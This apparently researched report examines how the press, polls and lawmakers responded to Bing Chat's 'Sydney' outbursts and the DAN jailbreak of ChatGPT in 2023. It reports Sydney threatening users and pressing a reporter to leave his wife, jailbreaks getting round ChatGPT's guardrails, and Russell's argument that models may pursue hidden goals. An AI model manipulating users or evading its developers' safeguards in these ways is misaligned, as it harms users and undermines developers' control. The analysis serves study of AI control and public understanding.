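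The column's best evidence of poor control is Scott's admission that he could not explain the chatbot's behaviour. Roose gave this half a sentence, though he added that, because of how these models work, "we may never know exactly why" they respond as they do. If the people who built a product can't explain its behaviour, they will have trouble guaranteeing that a fix works, but Roose did not make this point.

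Gary Marcus thought journalists had failed before Sydney became news. "The media failed us here," he wrote in his essay for Communications of the ACM. He was particularly bothered by Roose's first column, which he thought had announced a revolution without probing the product hard enough or consulting sceptics such as himself, Margaret Mitchell and Melanie Mitchell.

The complaint about probing is fair, because Roose found Sydney in one evening once he went looking. He told The Ringer that he did so because other users' screenshots were already circulating. Newser's *Microsoft* (2023) reported that some other reviewers who had also praised the new Bing were now alarmed by it.

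Calling a sceptic may not have helped. In the same essay, Marcus wrote that "we all assumed" Bing Chat was more or less ChatGPT with a bigger model, and that its behaviour had puzzled many people. He would surely have warned Roose about false answers, but probably not about threats and declarations of love, because he had not expected them either.

A year later, in *What happened next when a chatbot told me to leave my wife*, Roose described "wall-to-wall" coverage of his column and wrote that other companies had responded by stripping the personality from their chatbots. The most common complaint he now heard was that chatbots were boring. He thought Microsoft had been right to restrain Sydney, but he regretted the strength of the backlash.

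Roose knew that people could make chatbots misbehave. He mentioned pranksters who had got a car dealership's chatbot to offer them a new SUV for a dollar, but he told this as a funny story. His main point was that the companies had overcorrected, which assumes that they could correct a chatbot's behaviour when they wanted to. On this evidence, the journalist most closely associated with Sydney did not conclude that the training method had failed.

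Longreads describes a later column in which Roose found that some chatbots responded to his name with hostility. He concluded that they had learned from articles about Sydney to associate him with the end of a prominent chatbot.

### Whether Roose steered the conversation

While Marcus complained that Roose had probed too little, others complained that he had steered the chatbot into saying what he wanted. "It's a chat bot, Kevin", a February 2023 essay in the technology and politics publication Pirate Wires, makes this objection most fully. By the time of the essay, Roose's tweet about the conversation had 4.2 million impressions.

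An essay in Pirate Wires argued that "Bing worked" and that Roose was "making scary faces in a mirror". It went through the transcript and found that he had supplied much of the plot, starting with the "shadow self". When he protested that the engineers' secrecy about their names was unfair, the chatbot agreed in almost the same words. When he suggested that its makers were afraid it would betray them, it invented earlier AI systems that had betrayed their makers. Even its list of destructive acts, which included spreading fake news, looked like a list of journalists' fears.

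Sean McGregor of the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, gave a more careful version of this reading in March. *How to Understand Large Language Models through Improv* (McGregor, 2023) compared chatbots to improvising comedians, who follow the rule "Yes, and" by accepting whatever their partner has established and adding to it. Microsoft's hidden instructions established a helpful, positive character. Roose then introduced a dark hidden self, and the chatbot tried to continue a scene that contained both.

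McGregor also used this idea to explain the deleted answers. A separate program seemed to replace unacceptable messages with refusals. If the refusals became part of the conversation, the chatbot would treat them as its own lines and become more likely to refuse. But each new message from Roose made the refusals a smaller part of the text, so the conversation gradually turned dark again.

He used ChatGPT to show how easily a pattern can override an instruction. He told it never to reply with the phrase "two bits", and it agreed. He then typed "Shave and a haircut", the start of a well-known musical joke, and it replied "two bits", then recognised the joke and apologised. One exchange is little evidence of how often this happens, but it does show the mechanism without any talk of love or hidden desires.

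The improvisation reading is convincing for the shadow self, which Roose asked for repeatedly, but much less so for the last part of the conversation. An improviser following "Yes, and" would have accepted the change of subject when Roose asked about films or programming languages, but Bing Chat kept returning to love. Pirate Wires wondered, without evidence, whether the declaration of love was a safety response to a user who sounded depressed. McGregor claimed that the hidden rules, the earlier messages or the statistics of human speech online could explain every reply. But the statistics of human speech could explain almost any reply after the fact, so they don't explain why Bing Chat kept returning to love instead of discussing films.

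Pirate Wires made an error too, claiming that Bing Chat was searching through previous conversations when the chatbot kept no memory between sessions. It also accused Roose of never explaining in his tweets, the transcript or its introduction how the system worked, but it left out his column. Roose wrote in the column, before describing the conversation, that such models predict the next words in a sequence, and he returned to the point near the end.

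Even where the objection is right, it offers little reassurance about control. If a user's messages could rewrite the chatbot's character, Microsoft's instructions controlled it only weakly. McGregor recognized this and wanted the company held responsible for everything its chatbot produced. He also called for global controls on where people give power to "such fickle and brittle systems".

### Ten articles compared

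The table compares ten articles about Bing Chat, jailbreaks or both. It is an illustrative sample, weighted towards American outlets and longer explanatory pieces, so it cannot show how common each frame was.

| Article | Cause it gave | Main sources quoted | Alignment or control |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Verge on Bing, February | An unpredictable tool on public trial | Chats that users posted online | Called the tool unpredictable |
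| The Washington Post on DAN, February | Text prediction; a model that pleases users; weak safeguards | Walker, Ceze, Kevin Liu | Warned about flimsy safeguards; called a runaway-AI scenario "far-fetched" |
| O’Brien on Bing, February | Haste to beat Google | Microsoft, Arvind Narayanan, Bing Chat | Narayanan objected to treating the failures as a matter of tone |
| Roose's second column, in The Irish Times, February | Text prediction, a long chat and his own questions; exact cause unknown | Scott, Ben Thompson | Feared harmful influence and, later, dangerous acts |
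| Mollman on Bing and bias in ChatGPT, February | Biases in training data; a user pushing the limits | Scott, Sam Altman, OpenAI's blog | Neither |
| *Bing Unbound* on both, February | Long chats that confused the model; limits of the technology | Microsoft, users' chats | Called text generators "alarmingly unpredictable" |
| Marcus in Communications of the ACM on Bing, February | Missing guardrails, or RLHF that failed on a new model | Narayanan | Warned that no new version came with a guarantee of safety |
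| Pirate Wires on Bing, February | A chatbot mirroring Roose and frightening stories online | Roose's transcript | Dismissed the fear of Bing, but accepted that AI raises other legitimate concerns |
| McGregor on Bing, March | Hidden instructions, Roose's messages and patterns in online text | Roose's transcript | Called for global controls on brittle systems |
| Metz on jailbreaks, April | Enthusiasts working to get round the guardrails | Alex Albert, Mark Riedl, OpenAI | Described a continuing race between jailbreaks and fixes |

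Most of these writers raised the question of control, usually by calling the chatbots unpredictable or their safeguards weak. Few connected it to alignment, and Roose, The Washington Post, Mollman, The Batch, Marcus and Pirate Wires discussed the failures without using the term. The idea was available at the time. Evan Hubinger published his collection of "blatantly, aggressively misaligned" replies from Bing Chat that same month, but he was writing for people who already worried about AI.

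The choice of sources may help explain this. The journalists quoted company executives, users and computer scientists, but nobody in the table was known mainly for alignment research. Roose, in his column, and Mollman, in his article, both included Scott's explanation that long, strange chats lead to strange answers, and neither quoted an independent expert to challenge it.

The Washington Post's story about DAN came closest to the larger argument. It warned that weak safeguards could become dangerous as AI systems grew more capable, and gave the example of software for finding medicines that could also discover biological weapons. It used the word "far-fetched" when it mentioned the thought experiment about a powerful AI told to make as many paper clips as possible, which illustrates the danger of an AI pursuing the wrong goal. Readers would have learned that people could misuse chatbots,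 but not that some researchers saw the jailbreaks as early evidence of how AI might behave even when nobody was misusing it.

### How the frame changes the lesson

People who think Bing Chat was a rushed product will want companies to test for longer, but that doesn't call the training method into question. Someone who thinks its makers could not control it will question the method and doubt that longer testing is enough, because testers can't try every situation and the training does not guarantee good behaviour in the ones they miss.

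Roose told The Ringer that Microsoft was "clearly surprised" and had not anticipated that people would use the chatbot as he did. Its surprise could mean that the company had not tried hard enough to imagine a long personal conversation, or that any company releasing a general-purpose chatbot will fail to anticipate some uses.

Later evidence partly supports both views. OpenAI's reported warning to Microsoft and the better behavior of OpenAI's own version of GPT-4 suggest that haste explains much of Sydney's behavior. But users could still jailbreak GPT-4, so the extra training had not made it reliable. Haste therefore explains Bing Chat's failures fairly well, but it is a rather poor explanation for the DAN jailbreak.

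Blaming Sydney's behavior on Microsoft's haste can leave intact the illusion that chatbots were under control. If haste was the problem, ChatGPT's politeness still looks like the result of proper care by its maker, so a reader could be shocked by Sydney and go on trusting every other chatbot.

Explaining the failures as text prediction can also preserve the belief that chatbots were under control, if people take the explanation to mean that the user was to blame. It does not have to mean that, as McGregor's conclusion shows. Predicting text is how these systems work in general, so a company that sells one has to make sure it behaves well with difficult users as well as easy ones.

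People who saw Sydney's behavior as a comic malfunction thought it needed a repair, and Microsoft seemed to supply one within days. Those who thought the chatbot had feelings were more likely to ask whether it was suffering or plotting than how Microsoft had trained it. In both cases, people could know about the failure without learning much about how reliably training keeps a chatbot polite.

### What larger studies of the news found

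News coverage included worries about losing control of AI well before these failures. *Landscape of Generative AI in Global News* (2024) cites an analysis of 30 years of New York Times coverage that found a mostly optimistic tone but growing concern about loss of control in later years. It is hard to tell whether the events of early 2023 added to that concern.

*How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) examined 5,846 articles that mentioned AI, published by 18 popular free news sites in the six months before and after ChatGPT's release, a period that ended in May 2023. Software labelled 49,120 sentences by the type of situation they described, such as a warning or a risk. The average number of articles a month rose from 132 to 842, and the share with at least one danger-related label rose from 37.7 to 44.8 percent.

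Two people also read 400 of the danger-related sentences, half from each period. One judged that AI was the source of the danger in 35 percent of the earlier sentences and 64 percent of the later ones, and the other put the figures at 31 and 67.5 percent. Much of the increase came from sentences about specific abuses such as fraud. The share of sentences about vague or unspecified threats from AI also roughly doubled, from 13 to 28 percent by one reader's count and from 16 to 30.5 percent by the other's.

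Coverage therefore became more worried, but not necessarily about control. Articles that mentioned artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do a wide range of tasks as well as people, stayed at about 1.9 percent of the total, though their number rose from 15 to 100 because total coverage grew so much. The study can't separate the effect of Sydney from that of ChatGPT's release or other AI news that spring. It also left out subscription sites, including The New York Times and The Washington Post.

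Ryazanov and colleagues also looked for language that gave AI a human role, such as thinking or speaking. The share of sentences with such language fell from 3.22 to 2.33 percent, even though phrases like "AI said" became more common. The fall may partly be because stories about what AI "thinks" a celebrity will look like in old age were popular in the earlier period. The two readers often disagreed about what counted as humanising language, so this is weak evidence about whether the press became more or less likely to portray AI as a machine with feelings.

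Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, came closer to measuring press coverage of control. They used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to find 12,385 articles from six countries that reported harms or risks from AI between January 2022 and October 2024, and to sort them into seven categories. On 300 examples that they also sorted themselves, GPT-4o scored 0.90 out of a possible 1. Of the articles from the United States, 20 percent covered failures and limitations in the safety of AI systems, and 37.3 percent covered social, economic and environmental harms.

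That category includes both unreliable chatbots and AI that might destroy humanity, and American outlets seemed to emphasise different parts. Allaham and colleagues cite left-leaning coverage that described ChatGPT as relying on "crude guardrails that can be easily broken". Right-leaning outlets wrote more about extinction and loss of control over civilisation. These are only examples, but they suggest that readers often saw brittle guardrails and loss of control as separate stories. The argument that DAN and Sydney are evidence about more powerful systems depends on connecting the two.

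A related study, *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025), shows how researchers' categories can hide that connection. It covered 16,312 articles from 27 countries, again sorted by GPT-4o, and grouped misalignment with human extinction under "existential risks". Performance and safety problems had categories of their own. A story about a chatbot insulting users against its developer's wishes would probably not have counted as misalignment, even though it fits the broad meaning of the word.

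An alarmed story about AI may reflect the generally negative tone of the news rather than a judgement about AI. In *The Many Morals of AI*, Piper and Pearman (2026) used two language models to extract the implied lessons of 8,924 articles about AI and 4,000 comparison articles, published by 12 outlets in North America, China, India and the Middle East from January 2022 to September 2024. North American articles about AI were 15.1 percentage points more likely than those elsewhere to carry a cautionary lesson. But North American news was more negative in general, and its comparison articles were even more negative than its articles about AI. Adjusting for the tone of each article reduced the gap to 5 points.

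## Whether public opinion changed

Americans became much more worried about AI between December 2022 and the summer of 2023, when DAN and Sydney became famous. It is less clear why, and even less clear whether the newly worried people had concluded that developers could not control their chatbots, because pollsters almost never asked about that.

### Pew's figures before and after

The best evidence of a change comes from the Pew Research Center, a polling organisation in Washington. Since December 2022 it has asked American adults, in the same words, whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes them feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or both equally. In 2021 it used a longer question that began by explaining what AI programs do. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) gives the whole series, in percentages:

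| Field dates | More concerned | Both equally | More excited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 November 2021 (older wording) | 37 | 45 | 18 |
| 12–18 December 2022 | 38 | 46 | 15 |
| 31 July–6 August 2023 | 52 | 36 | 10 |
| 12–18 August 2024 | 51 | 38 | 11 |
| 9–15 June 2025 | 50 | 38 | 10 |
| 22–28 June 2026 | 52 | 37 | 9 |

The share who were mainly concerned rose by 14 points in under eight months. Sampling error can't explain the rise. Pew surveyed 11,201 people in the summer of 2023, and even its smaller 2026 survey of 3,488 people had a margin of error of only 1.8 points. Alec Tyson, an associate director of research at Pew, told TechNewsWorld that it was "a notable shift in public opinion". The group with mixed feelings shrank by ten points and the excited group by five, so the concerned share could have risen this much without many people switching from excited to concerned.

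The figure then stopped rising and has stayed between 50 and 52 percent for three years, even though AI has become far more capable. Opinion shifted more within age groups. In Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), concern among adults under 30 rose from 42 percent in 2023 to 55 percent in 2026, while among people aged 50 to 64 it fell from 59 to 47 percent. The younger group's worry may have more to do with jobs than with badly behaved chatbots. The share of under-30s who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 61 to 73 percent between 2024 and 2026.

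Two other surveys show a change in the same direction, but they were taken further apart. Morning Consult's *A Perspective of Americans’ Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a poll for the Stevens Institute of Technology, questioned 2,200 adults on 8–10 September 2021. Of these, 48 percent thought the positives of greater AI use in everyday life outweighed the negatives. In Stevens Institute of Technology's *TechPulse Report* (2023), the figure was 38 percent.

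The other survey is the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey. The nonprofit Sentience Institute put identical statements to 1,232 adults in November and December 2021 and to 1,169 in April and May 2023. Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues (2024) report that the share of respondents who agreed that AI might harm them personally rose from 50.7 to 58.7 percent, and the share who agreed that it might harm people in the United States rose from 64.5 to 70.4 percent. Some of the increase could have come before ChatGPT's release, though Pew's nearly flat figures for 2021 and 2022 suggest that most of it came later.

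The belief that AI could eventually threaten human existence had become more common before Bing Chat misbehaved. *The public supports regulating AI for safety* (Stein-Perlman, 2023) compares two Monmouth University polls and finds that the share who held this belief rose from 44 percent in 2015 to 55 percent in 2023. Monmouth released the second poll on 15 February 2023, the day before Kevin Roose's column about Sydney, so the column cannot have affected the answers. Answers to a broader question had barely changed since 2015. In the 2023 poll, 41 percent expected AI to do more harm than good, 9 percent expected more good than harm and 46 percent expected equal amounts (Monmouth University, 2023).

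### Other explanations for the rise

Pew asked its question in December 2022 and did not ask it again until the end of July 2023. Between those surveys, DAN went viral and Bing Chat threatened its users, but much else happened too. OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March, and two weeks later an open letter called for a six-month pause in training more powerful systems. In May Geoffrey Hinton, one of the scientists whose work led to modern AI, left Google and began warning about the technology. At the end of that month, hundreds of researchers and executives signed a statement that named extinction as a risk. ChatGPT was also spreading to schools and offices, where people could worry about cheating or their jobs without having heard of Sydney.

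Any of these could have raised concern, and a single before-and-after comparison cannot separate their effects. *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* names four likely drivers of public concern, including the problematic behaviour of existing AI systems. The list is plausible, but it doesn't show how much each driver contributed to the rise.

Some arithmetic limits what Sydney could have done alone. If a story changes the minds only of people who hear it, then

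$$\text{change in the poll} = \text{share who heard the story} \times \text{share of them who changed their answer}$$

In Morning Consult's *Mistrust and Misunderstanding* (2023), half of American adults had seen, read or heard at least something about AI-powered chatbots. Even if all of them had heard about Bing Chat's outbursts, which is surely too generous, the story would have had to make 28 percent of them newly "mainly concerned" to produce the 14-point rise that Pew measured. If only a quarter of adults had heard the story, it would have had to do so for 56 percent of them. Since 38 percent of adults were already mainly concerned, that would be about nine in ten of those who had heard the story and weren't already mainly concerned.

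The calculation leaves out people who learned about Sydney later in the year, or who never heard the name but read the gloomier coverage that followed. Sydney may well have contributed a few points, but it is unlikely to account for most of the change.

The people most likely to know about Sydney and DAN were presumably those who had heard a lot about AI. In Pew Research Center's *Growing public concern about the role of artificial intelligence in daily life*, concern rose by 16 points in this group, to 47 percent, and by 19 points among people who had heard only a little, to 58 percent. If knowledge of particular failures had driven the change, one would expect a larger rise among those who had heard a lot. The comparison is rough because AI was becoming better known and people were moving from one group to the other. The result was similar in Monmouth University's February poll, where fear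 of extinction was about as common among people who paid close attention to AI news as among those who had heard little or nothing.

The polling company Morning Consult surveyed 2,205 adults on 17–19 February 2023. The survey began the day after Roose's column appeared, which was also the day Microsoft capped Bing Chat's conversations. Its report, *AI-Powered Search Engines Driving Concerns Over Accuracy, Bias*, says that 63 percent worried that AI would encourage harmful behaviour, and nearly two in three were concerned that AI applications could learn to function independently of humans.

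These figures are high, but there is no earlier wave to show whether they rose after Sydney. Even more people were worried about things that had little to do with Sydney, such as data privacy (three in four) and misinformation (seven in ten). People given a list of possible dangers also tend to say that most of them are concerning.

Morning Consult's next relevant poll, *National Tracking Poll #2304010* (2023), came too late to show whether the Sydney episode had changed opinion. It surveyed 2,203 adults on 3–6 April, when GPT-4 was already out and the pause letter had been in the news for about a week. Roughly three in five were concerned about artificial general intelligence and nearly as many would support a pause in advanced AI development, according to Morning Consult's *Most of the Public Believes Artificial Intelligence Tools Can Achieve Singularity*. Worry may still have been growing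 then. Between May and July, the Sentience Institute repeated YouGov's April questions about extinction and a pause. *Public Opinion on AI Safety* (Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis, 2023) reports slightly higher figures for both, though from a different panel of respondents.

### Whether people thought AI was under control

Worrying about AI is different from doubting that its developers control it. A person might worry because they think OpenAI can make ChatGPT do whatever the company wants. Someone else might think that nobody controls chatbots and be amused rather than worried.

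The two attitudes are only loosely related. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) analysed responses from 1,099 American adults to a supplement to the AIMS survey, which ran from May to July 2023. People who saw more risk in AI tended to trust the AI industry less, with a correlation of −0.39. Squaring the correlation shows that differences in one attitude account for only about 15 percent of the differences in the other. Pew's series on concern is therefore a poor substitute for a series on control.

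One question in that supplement comes very close to measuring the illusion of control. People were asked whether they trusted an AI's creators to keep "all current and future versions" of it under control, and could answer yes, no or not sure. Only 27 percent said yes, according to the Sentience Institute.

Yet Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues report that 57.2 percent of people in the same supplement agreed that humanity will be able to control powerful AI systems. Part of the gap arises because the 57.2 percent excludes people who had no opinion, while the 27 percent is a share of all respondents. The questions also differ a good deal. Humanity could control an AI system through laws, or by switching it off, even if the company that built it failed to control it. And because the other question covers "all current and future versions", a careful engineer might answer no while thinking that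 today's chatbots were well under control.

Depending on the question's wording, either a quarter or more than half of Americans believed in mid-2023 that chatbots were under control. The supplement was run only once, so neither figure can show whether the belief had weakened since January.

Morning Consult asked a similar question closer to the event. More than two in five adults disagreed that AI would be developed responsibly, and a similar share disagreed that it would be "easily controlled". These answers probably come from the survey of 17–19 February, since several other figures are identical. So fewer than three in five people could have believed that AI would be easy to control, and the true share was lower because some had no opinion. At least in the week of Sydney's fame, the public did not generally believe that AI was easy to control.

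The public may not have been under an illusion about chatbots before Sydney. YouGov found that 54 percent of Americans had heard "nothing at all" about ChatGPT and that 6 percent had used it. According to eMarketer (2023), the poll surveyed 1,000 adults on 24–27 January 2023, less than two weeks before Microsoft announced the new Bing. People who had never heard of ChatGPT could not have been misled by how well it behaved. If Marcus was right that ChatGPT created an illusion, the people who held it were mostly a minority who used the chatbot or followed the news about it. Even if Sydney had changed all of their minds, a national poll would barely have shown it.

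No pollster in 2023 seems to have asked people whether they had heard of Sydney or DAN, or to have recorded anyone naming either as a reason for distrust. There is no direct evidence that the failures changed whether the public believed chatbots were under control.

Pollsters have since asked more about control, but mainly about what people want. The AP-NORC Center, a partnership between the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, surveyed 2,140 adults on 24–28 September 2026, with a margin of error of 2.9 points. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64 percent thought AI was developing too quickly, 8 percent too slowly, and about a quarter at the right pace. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the US government to ensure that AI stays under human control, and supporters of both parties gave similar answers.

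In *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, the Associated Press's story on the poll, Ortutay and Sanders (2026) describe the risk of AI evading human control as "once the stuff of science fiction" and now a more pressing concern. The poll is good evidence that people care about control but weaker evidence that they think developers lack it, because someone who believed AI was safely under control would also want it to stay there.

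Other polls from 2026 had similar findings about the pace of AI. *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (Pew Research Center, 2026) reports that 63 percent held this view in a survey of 17–23 February. At the end of May, YouGov (2026) found that majorities of Democrats, Republicans and independents agreed. People who hold this view may doubt that AI's makers control it, or they may be worried about their jobs.

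### Experiments on failures and warnings

An experiment can avoid the problem of timing by showing a failure to some people and not to others. Nobody appears to have done this with Sydney or DAN, so neither one's effect on trust has been measured. The most similar experiments have a different purpose.

In *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned each of 960 Americans one of 24 stories in which a fictional chatbot called Waso fails. The stories drew on reported incidents and covered 12 kinds of failure. In one, Waso cites a local law that does not exist. In another, it recommends a recipe containing nuts to someone cooking for a friend with a nut allergy.

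Participants were widely aware of failures they could see in a chatbot's output, such as invented facts, but often unaware of failures that began earlier, in how a developer collected data or decided to release the product. This fits the reaction to Bing Chat fairly well, since anyone could see that a threat was wrong, but connecting it to the chatbot's training took more knowledge.

The study measured what people noticed, not how much a failure changes their trust. It did not treat jailbreaks as a separate kind of failure, because they overlapped with malicious use and broken guardrails. In one of its stories about guardrails, Waso refuses an author's request for a story involving child characters, which is closer to how an overcautious chatbot behaves than to what Sydney did.

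Researchers have also measured opinions before and after people encounter arguments about AI danger. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed the audience of a Harvard book talk on 11 March 2026 about how large they thought the risk was, how confident they were and how much priority it deserved. The audience had chosen to attend, and people who have just heard a speaker make a case may lean towards it only briefly. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) asked AI experts to rate nine statements before and after some reading. One was that artificial general intelligence is "too far away to be worth worrying about".

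Both studies are about arguments, whereas a news story that a chatbot compared a reporter to Hitler describes an event. Its readers have to come up with the argument about control themselves or get it from the press. The story's effect on an ordinary reader could therefore be much larger or smaller than an effect measured in a lecture hall or among experts.

### Why people use chatbots they distrust

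Chatbot use has kept growing, which might suggest that any public wariness Sydney caused has faded. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) found that the share of Americans who use AI daily in their personal lives rose from 14 percent in April 2025 to 21 percent that November, when NORC surveyed 1,090 adults. The share who never used it fell from 51 to 38 percent. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found that about a quarter of adults were using chatbots every day by February 2026. It also reported a substantial rise in use since the summer of 2024, although Pew had changed the question between surveys.

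*The Age of Artificial Intelligence*, a poll Quinnipiac University published in March 2026, found that Americans were using AI more while their views of it soured and their trust stayed low. Trust was already low a month after the Sydney episode. Marist Poll's *Artificial Intelligence & ChatGPT* surveyed 1,327 adults on 20–23 March 2023 and found that 68 percent had little or no trust in products like ChatGPT to provide accurate information. Among people with a ChatGPT account, the figure was 30 percent.

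People can reasonably use chatbots they distrust. They can ask for a first draft and then check it, or use a chatbot only where a mistake would do no harm. Some people have little choice. Daily use at work rose from 15 to 23 percent in the same NORC surveys, and some of those workers were presumably following instructions. Companies have also put chatbots into search engines and other software, so some people use them without having decided to. Stevens Institute of Technology (2024) found that three in four adults thought it likely that individuals, businesses or the government would misuse AI, yet 52 percent of employed graduates said generative AI tools were still worth using.

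Patrick Murray, who directed Monmouth University's polling institute, described the same pattern to its student newspaper, The Outlook (2023). He thought the big headlines about AI covered its failures, such as those of self-driving cars and facial recognition. He said people became more fearful as a result but still relied on AI "more and more to manage our own lives".

Exposure to AI predicts trust in it fairly well. Bullock and colleagues measured how often people encountered AI systems and stories about AI, and found that this exposure had a correlation of 0.49 with trust in AI technologies. The survey data don't establish whether exposure builds trust or trusting people seek AI out. Exposure had a correlation of only −0.11 with perceived risk, which accounts for about 1 percent of the differences between people, so those who encountered AI most often thought it nearly as dangerous as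 everyone else did.

None of this is closely related to control. To trust a chatbot with a recipe, a person only has to believe that it is usually right about recipes. They can rely on it for that every day without having an opinion about whether its developer could stop it from threatening someone.

### How to measure the effect of one failure

A researcher could still run a decent experiment on Sydney, because many people have never heard of it. The researcher would screen out those who had and randomly give each of the others one of four short articles of equal length. One would describe Roose's conversation with Bing Chat, one a DAN jailbreak, one a chatbot that politely gave a wrong answer, and one the launch of the new Bing without any failure. Including the polite mistake would let the researcher separate the effect of hostility from the effect of learning that chatbots make errors.

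Everyone would then answer Pew's question about concern and a narrower one about control, such as whether a company can reliably stop its chatbot from behaving in ways the company does not want. They would answer both again a month later, to see whether any change lasted. A larger version could vary the article's explanation, so that some people read that Microsoft had been hasty and others that nobody knew how to control such systems.

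The groups would have to be large. Suppose that 27 percent of the people who read about the launch trust developers to stay in control, as in the AIMS supplement, and that reading about Sydney lowers this to 22 percent. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent level of significance, each group needs about

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2 \times (0.27 \times 0.73 + 0.22 \times 0.78)}{(0.27-0.22)^2} \approx 1{,}160$$

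people, or more than 4,600 for the four groups, before anyone drops out. If the story lowered trust by ten points, about 265 people per group would be enough.

This experiment would measure how people react to Sydney now, after years of living with chatbots, and a single article in a survey is less exposure than a week of headlines. Measuring the public's reaction to the next failure as it happens requires a panel of people who answer the same questions every few weeks. The survey would also need an open question, so that it doesn't prompt people to think of the incident. *Surveys Considered Harmful?* (2024) includes a pilot questionnaire that takes this approach, asking people for stories about the risks of AI that they have heard from others, and then how they heard them.

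The researcher could then compare people who mentioned the incident with people who did not:

$$\text{effect} = (\text{after} - \text{before})_{\text{heard}} - (\text{after} - \text{before})_{\text{not heard}}$$

The subtraction removes the effect of anything that moved both groups equally, but not of events that mainly reached people who follow the news. Someone who had heard of Sydney was also more likely to hear about the pause letter. Only well-timed interviews could solve this problem. Interviews in early February 2023, at the end of February and just before GPT-4 appeared on 14 March would have separated Sydney's effect from that of nearly everything that came after it. Pew already had a suitable panel, but its surveys asking about concern were more than seven months apart.

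## What lawmakers and safety advocates made of the failures

Sydney was a memorable example for people who already feared advanced AI, and several of them used it in 2023 to argue for caution or regulation. That doesn't show that it changed any government decision, since lawmakers who hear a witness cite an event may act for other reasons or not act at all.

Connor Leahy, chief executive of the AI safety company Conjecture, was among the first to cite the episode. In February he told Time that Bing Chat was "the type of system that I expect will become existentially dangerous". "These things are alien," he said, and he saw no reason to expect a huge pile of mathematics trained on the internet to be normal or understandable. The "alien" remark also appears in *Bing's threats are a warning shot*, an essay from the weeks after the episode.

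That argument applies equally to a polite chatbot, whose inner workings are just as obscure, though Sydney's threats may have made people more willing to listen to the argument.

### The pause letter and Marcus's testimony

At a Senate Judiciary Committee hearing on 16 May 2023, senators and witnesses discussed the March open letter calling for a six-month pause (official transcript, *Oversight of A.I.*, 2024). The witnesses were Sam Altman of OpenAI, Christina Montgomery of IBM and Gary Marcus, who had signed the letter. Marcus said he took it "spiritually, not literally". He had signed to draw attention to the problems, and he cared less about halting research than about stopping companies from releasing systems to 100 million people without outside review. Altman wanted safety standards rather than a "calendar-clock pause". Senator Cory Booker said "Nobody's pausing" and thought the idea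 unrealistic.

None of them linked the letter to Sydney or to jailbreaks. Sydney may still have influenced the letter's writers, but GPT-4 is the more obvious trigger. OpenAI had released it only two weeks before the letter appeared, and Marcus described the letter as aimed at systems like GPT-5.

Marcus brought up Sydney near the end of the hearing, when Booker asked about the power of a few large companies. He said its release was why he had "radically changed the shape of my own life". He had expected false answers, but otherwise the release "didn't go the way I thought it would". Microsoft had withdrawn Tay and Meta had withdrawn Galactica after problems with each, and he would have temporarily withdrawn Bing Chat too. When Microsoft kept it online, he shifted from writing mainly about technical questions to focusing on policy.

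He used Sydney to warn Booker that others could buy a company like OpenAI and do what they liked with it, though he thought Altman's values were clear. He did not argue that a training method had failed, although in February he had suspected that RLHF might not have carried over to the new model. Booker then asked Altman about corporate power, and no senator asked about Sydney.

### What the senators worried about

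Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's senior Republican, listed the risks he had heard about: lost jobs, invasion of privacy, manipulation of people's behaviour and opinions, and damage to elections. He did not mention a chatbot that its own maker could not control. Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, reminded Altman of his description of superhuman machine intelligence as probably "the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", then suggested that Altman might have been thinking of jobs. The word "jailbreaks" came up once, in passing, when Blumenthal asked about self-aware AI.

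Senators had tried chatbots themselves, and a false answer from ChatGPT alarmed Amy Klobuchar. When she and her staff asked it for a tweet about long lines at a polling place in Bloomington, Minnesota, it wrote one directing voters to 1234 Elm Street, an address it had made up.

Montgomery told the senators, "These systems are within our control today." Marcus, who spoke next, called them "powerful, reckless, and difficult to control". IBM mainly sells to businesses, so Montgomery may not have had chatbots like Bing's in mind. Still, this was three months after Sydney, and no senator asked the two witnesses to explain their disagreement.

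The hearing came closest to discussing trained politeness when Mazie Hirono asked how GPT-4 refused harmful requests. Altman named some kinds of content it refused, such as violence and encouragement of self-harm. Marcus told her that nobody knew how to build a system that fully understood harm. He said developers collect labelled examples and the system checks whether something new resembles them. Nobody mentioned the DAN prompts, which had exploited this weakness.

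### Russell's testimony

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, gave Sydney much more weight in his evidence for another hearing, on 25 July. In *Written Testimony of Stuart Russell*, Russell (2023) used Roose's conversation to argue that language models may be forming their own objectives and that nobody has a way to discover what they are.

Russell argued that a language model learns to imitate how people choose words, and people choose words to achieve goals, such as selling a product or persuading someone to marry them. He thought a model would probably learn these goals along with the words, much as a model trained on several languages learns to keep them apart. Something in a conversation then activates one of the goals, and the model chooses words that serve it. He suggested that the conversation with Roose activated a "marry me" goal. The goals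 need not be consistent, so the same model might try to persuade one user that global warming is a serious threat and another that it is a hoax.

If Russell was right, Sydney could have been imitating people and pursuing a goal at the same time. Much of the dispute about its threats had assumed it was doing one or the other. Russell's account also explains why the chatbot kept returning to love when Roose asked about rakes, which the comparison with improvised comedy explained poorly.

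But the lines Russell quoted are repetitive, with many variations on "You're you, and I'm me". Someone trying to win a person over would normally change tactics after failing. Bing Chat did so a little, by telling Roose that his marriage was loveless, but much of the passage also reads like a model stuck in a loop. We can't tell from the transcript whether Bing Chat was pursuing an objective or repeating itself, and Russell claimed only that models "may be" forming objectives.

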